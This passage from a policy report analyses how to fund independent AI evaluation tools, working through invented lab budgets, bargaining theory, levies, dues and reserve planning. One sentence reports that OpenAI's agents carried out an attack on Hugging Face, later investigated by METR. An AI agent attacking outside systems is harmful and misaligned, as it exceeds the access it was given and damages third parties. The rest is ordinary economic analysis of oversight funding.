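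Labs can still withdraw permission. A fund could reduce this risk by agreeing on access with each lab before it assigns an evaluator. The agreement would specify which models and records the evaluator may examine and for how long. The same terms would apply to whichever evaluator the draw selected. A lab could still refuse to renew the agreement unless a law required access, as the EU's AI Act can.

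Expertise is harder to separate from the labs. OpenAI gave Epoch technical help with FrontierMath as well as money, and many of the best-qualified testers have worked at labs. Some still own shares they can't yet sell. Banning all of them would leave too few testers, so it is more sensible to follow Apollo's rule and keep people off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

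Low pay can also undermine independence. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, especially as AI companies offered rapidly rising pay. An evaluator who expects to need a job at a lab soon has a reason to avoid offending it. A fund could require staff to wait six months before joining a company they had tested and pay them half their salary during that time, which would cost $50,000 for someone earning $200,000 a year.

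## Choosing a payer: a worked budget

Dues, government money and a levy fail in different ways, so a funder may want to combine them. The example below uses an invented budget of $20 million a year, with $12 million for an evaluation suite, $5 million for a red-team collection and $3 million for an incident database. All the figures about the four labs are also invented. At the costs estimated earlier, $12 million would maintain about ten 300-task suites. The database gets about 14 times the estimate for the AI Incident Database because its staff would also review confidential reports from labs.

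The payers are labs A to D from the first section. Their weights of 10, 6, 3 and 1 measure how much they value the tools. They spend $100 billion, $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion a year on AI. Without an agreement, A pays $10 million and the others pay nothing.

### Three ways to split the bill

A consortium could charge each lab $5 million. A charge of 0.01 percent of AI spending would raise the same total. The labs could also negotiate a split. Doubling the total from $10 million to $20 million is worth b_i ln 2 to lab i, or about 0.69 times its weight b_i. Each table cell gives a lab's payment, followed by the change in its net gain from the starting point, both in millions of dollars.

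| Lab | Equal dues | 0.01 percent charge | Negotiated split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (+11.9) | 10 (+6.9) | 14 (+2.9) |
| B | 5 (−0.8) | 6 (−1.8) | 3.7 (+0.5) |
| C | 5 (−2.9) | 3 (−0.9) | 1.8 (+0.3) |
| D | 5 (−4.3) | 1 (−0.3) | 0.5 (+0.2) |
| All four | 20 (+3.9) | 20 (+3.9) | 20 (+3.9) |

The joint gain is $3.9 million under every split, because the splits only move money between labs. Equal dues halve A's bill and charge D ten times as large a share of its AI spending as A. The 0.01 percent charge produces the same payments as the value-based dues discussed earlier, so again only A gains.

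Only the negotiated split leaves every lab better off. A could pay up to $16.9 million without ending up worse off, and the other three together would pay at most $6.9 million, so A's payment must be between $13.1 million and $16.9 million. At $14 million, A keeps three quarters of the joint gain, and the others may well ask for a larger share.

### Why a deal that helps every lab can still fail

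Each lab would do better still if the others signed and it didn't. If A left the negotiated split and the others kept paying their $6 million, A could add $4 million to reach the total it wants and end up $3.1 million better off than under the deal. B would gain $2.5 million by leaving, C $1.5 million and D $0.5 million.

The 0.01 percent charge has the same weakness. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, studied the Lindahl split for payers with the same logarithmic formula. Under this split, each payer's share of the cost matches its share of the benefit from the last dollar, which for these four labs gives exactly 10, 6, 3 and 1. They proved that at least one payer always gains by staying out if the rest go ahead. A payer gains from joining only if its weight is more than about 1.72 times the combined weight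 of all the others. A would need a weight above 17.2, so all four labs would rather stay out.

A pledge that binds only when enough labs sign removes much of this temptation. But the labs still have to agree on the shares, and only B knows how much B values the tools. If B claimed a weight of 4 instead of 6, it could say it would never pay more than $2.8 million. A needs at least $3.1 million from the other three together, so if they all claimed less than 44 percent of their true weights, A would conclude that no deal was possible.

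*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that when everyone must agree and only each party knows what the deal is worth to it, the chance of reaching a worthwhile deal falls towards zero as the number of parties grows. Four labs are few enough to have a reasonable chance of agreeing, but a fund that wants unanimous agreement from hundreds of banks and hospitals is more likely to fail.

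The cost of negotiating can also prevent a deal. D gains only about $193,000 from the negotiated split, less than the $202,278 that the Frontier Model Forum spent on legal fees in its first year. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, modelled parties that first decide whether to take part and then bargain, and found that even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient outcome. People may cooperate more than the theory predicts, though. When Hong and Lim (2016) ran this game as an experiment, players fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups.

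A legislature can avoid the negotiation by imposing the shares, and it doesn't have to use a flat rate. Suppose it charged 0.006 percent on the first $60 billion of AI spending and 0.026 percent on anything above. A would pay $14 million, B $3.6 million, C $1.8 million and D $0.6 million, and all four would be better off than at the start. But only A would pay the higher rate, so A might challenge the law in court for targeting one company.

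### What it costs when a payer fails

Now suppose the fund gets 60 percent of its money from a levy, 25 percent from the government and 15 percent from dues. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, also combines public and private money. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Separate committees choose and review its research so that neither sponsor controls the findings.

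If both the levy and the dues are proportional to AI spending, A pays $7.5 million, B $4.5 million, C $2.25 million and D $0.75 million. Because taxpayers cover a quarter of the budget, B, C and D together lose only about $0.6 million compared with the starting point.

The table shows how much the fund would lose in a year if one payer failed, and how much it would lose if that payer had supplied the whole budget.

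| Failure | Loss under the mix | Loss if this source paid for everything | Six-month reserve for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves the dues pool | $1.5 million (7.5%) | $10 million (50%) | $0.75 million |
| The government's funding lapses | $5 million (25%) | $20 million (100%) | $2.5 million |
| A court strikes down the levy | $12 million (60%) | $20 million (100%) | $6 million |

Dues alone would probably never raise $20 million, even though they look like the safest single source, because B, C and D would be worse off paying them.

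The mix makes a complete stop much less likely, but it barely changes the average loss. If each failure had a 5 percent chance in any year, the mix would lose an average of $925,000 a year, compared with $1 million for a levy or government funding alone. The failures may also happen in the same year. A legislature that turned against AI regulation could cut the appropriation and repeal the levy together, which would remove 85 percent of the budget.

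In the model, if a court struck down the levy, $8 million would remain, and A would add $2 million to bring the total back to the level it wants. A real lab might take months to add the money, and it could ask for a say in the tests in return.

Recent cases suggest how serious each failure would be. X, one of four founding members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a consortium of technology companies that share digital fingerprints of terrorist content, left in 2025. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) shows contributions of $3.76 million that year, about $520,000 more than its expenses. GIFCT also made dues compulsory for members and gained seven new ones, including Anthropic. But its three remaining founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, are all very large companies, whereas if A left the four-lab pool, no remaining lab of A's size could replace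 it.

Losing government money did more damage to MS-ISAC, a centre that helps American states and local governments defend against cyberattacks. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ended a $10 million partnership with the centre's operator, the Center for Internet Security (CIS). CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* says that CIS funded the affected services itself from March 2025 until the end of September and planned to charge for membership after that. Membership then fell by more than half, Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports. Some cities and counties couldn't afford the fees, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year. CIS lost most of its members even with almost seven months to prepare, so dues are a poor emergency replacement for lapsed government funding.

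A court loss may cost less than the table suggests. The EU's General Court annulled Meta's and TikTok's fees but let them stand for 12 months. That period starts only when the judgments become final, according to *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Both judgments were still under appeal in March 2026, so the 12 months had not begun.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that the Commission charged companies €54.8 million in 2025 to cover its 2026 costs, and that every company paid on time. Several were also suing, and the report lists 11 pending cases, including ones from Google, Amazon and Zalando. The legal problem may last for some time. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported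 in February that the Commission had made it a lower priority to establish the user-counting method at the centre of the dispute.

Another court might cancel a levy at once or order refunds. If it made the fund return two years of levy money, the fund would owe $24 million, more than its yearly budget. The levy is therefore the funding source most worth reducing if a safer one appears.

### Matching each tool to a payer

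The mix raises $12 million from the levy, $5 million from the government and $3 million from dues. Four questions help decide which tool each source should fund.

| Question | Evaluation suite | Red-team collection | Incident database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can non-payers be excluded? | Only from private test runs | Yes | Not without losing much of its value |
| Must service be unbroken? | Secure machines must keep running, but new tasks can wait | Members can use their copies for a while | New reports need prompt attention |
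| Must results be independent of labs? | Yes | Less so when labs test their own models | Yes |
| Does the public gain most? | Labs and the public both gain | Members gain most directly | Yes |
| Suggested payer | Levy, $12 million | Dues, $3 million; government, $2 million | Government, $3 million |

The levy is a good fit for the evaluation suite because the labs benefit from the suite but shouldn't control it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a similar compulsory fund for checking AI systems, and would keep both the companies and the evaluators out of the fund's governance. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

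Such a reserve would have been useful in 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, and that OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, paid for them. METR doesn't accept money from labs, but it relied on computing paid for by the company it was investigating. That sum is 2 percent of the $20 million budget.

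A court loss would affect the suite most, since the levy pays for all of it. In the smaller suite priced earlier, engineers and secure machines were 42 percent of the yearly cost. At the same ratio, keeping this suite running for six months without new tasks or new models would cost about $2.5 million. A reserve of that size is more realistic than the $6 million needed to replace the levy in full for that period.

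Dues suit the red-team collection because the fund can deny access to labs that don't pay, though this doesn't eliminate free-riding. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples of club goods that are underfunded because some parties do better by staying out at first and negotiating access once the good exists. A lab could let others pay to collect the attacks, then offer a small fee to see them. Charging late members the dues they missed would make waiting less attractive, but a new company should owe dues only for the years it was building frontier models.

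The government's $2 million would give university researchers and small developers supervised access to the attacks. Without it, the collection would serve only its members. If A left the dues pool, the collection would lose $1.5 million, or 30 percent of its budget, and the maintainers could buy fewer new attacks for a year.

Government money suits the incident database because charging readers would drive away many of the people it is meant to help, as fees did at MS-ISAC. Its editors also have to decide whether a lab's product caused harm, so labs should not be able to threaten their salaries. Because incidents will keep happening if an appropriation lapses, the government should commit for several years, and the database needs the reserve and notice period from the continuity plan. A reserve covering six months of its full budget would be $1.5 million.

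Tying each source to a tool makes the payments easier to justify to the payers, but it also concentrates the damage when a source is lost. If the fund instead pooled its money, a court loss would cut each tool's funding by 60 percent but close none of them. The law usually restricts how a fund can spend levies and appropriations, so only dues and reserves can easily move between tools. The founders should agree in advance when the administrator may move them.

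### Where another funder could choose differently

A funder who expects the government to miss payments could swap the sources. The levy would pay $3 million for the database and $9 million towards the suite, and the government would pay the suite's remaining $3 million. A lapse in government funding would then cut the suite's budget by a quarter and not affect the database. But a successful lawsuit against the levy would stop the database. The choice depends on whether a lapse or a court loss seems more likely, and a country with a record of late budgets and well-drafted levies has good reason to swap.

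*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that frontier companies should pay to have their systems checked because they create the risks and profit from them. If the levy replaced the government's share, it would supply 85 percent of the budget, and a court loss would cost $17 million instead of $12 million. Whether taxpayers should contribute also depends on how much the public benefits. With the public weight of 20 from the first section, the extra tools are worth $13.9 million to the public, more than the $5 million it pays. Taxpayers would lose money's worth only if the weight were below about 7.2.

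A funder who can't wait for a levy law could start with the other $8 million. A sensible split would fund the database in full and put the remaining $5 million into an evaluation suite of about 1,200 tasks, leaving the labs to exchange attacks among themselves. But dues would then pay for part of the suite, and the labs would have no special reason to contribute unless the fund sold them something, such as private test runs. The labs would also need to accept the safeguards on independence before the first payment.

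Other payers could replace some of those in the mix. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that insurers, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, could pay for audits of AI companies. Insurers lose money when a test misses a danger, so they have a better reason than labs to want accurate results. They would be well suited to fund part of the suite once enough of them insure against AI accidents. The paper also notes there is little evidence on which of these arrangements works best, so a funder could reasonably try one for three years before committing to it.
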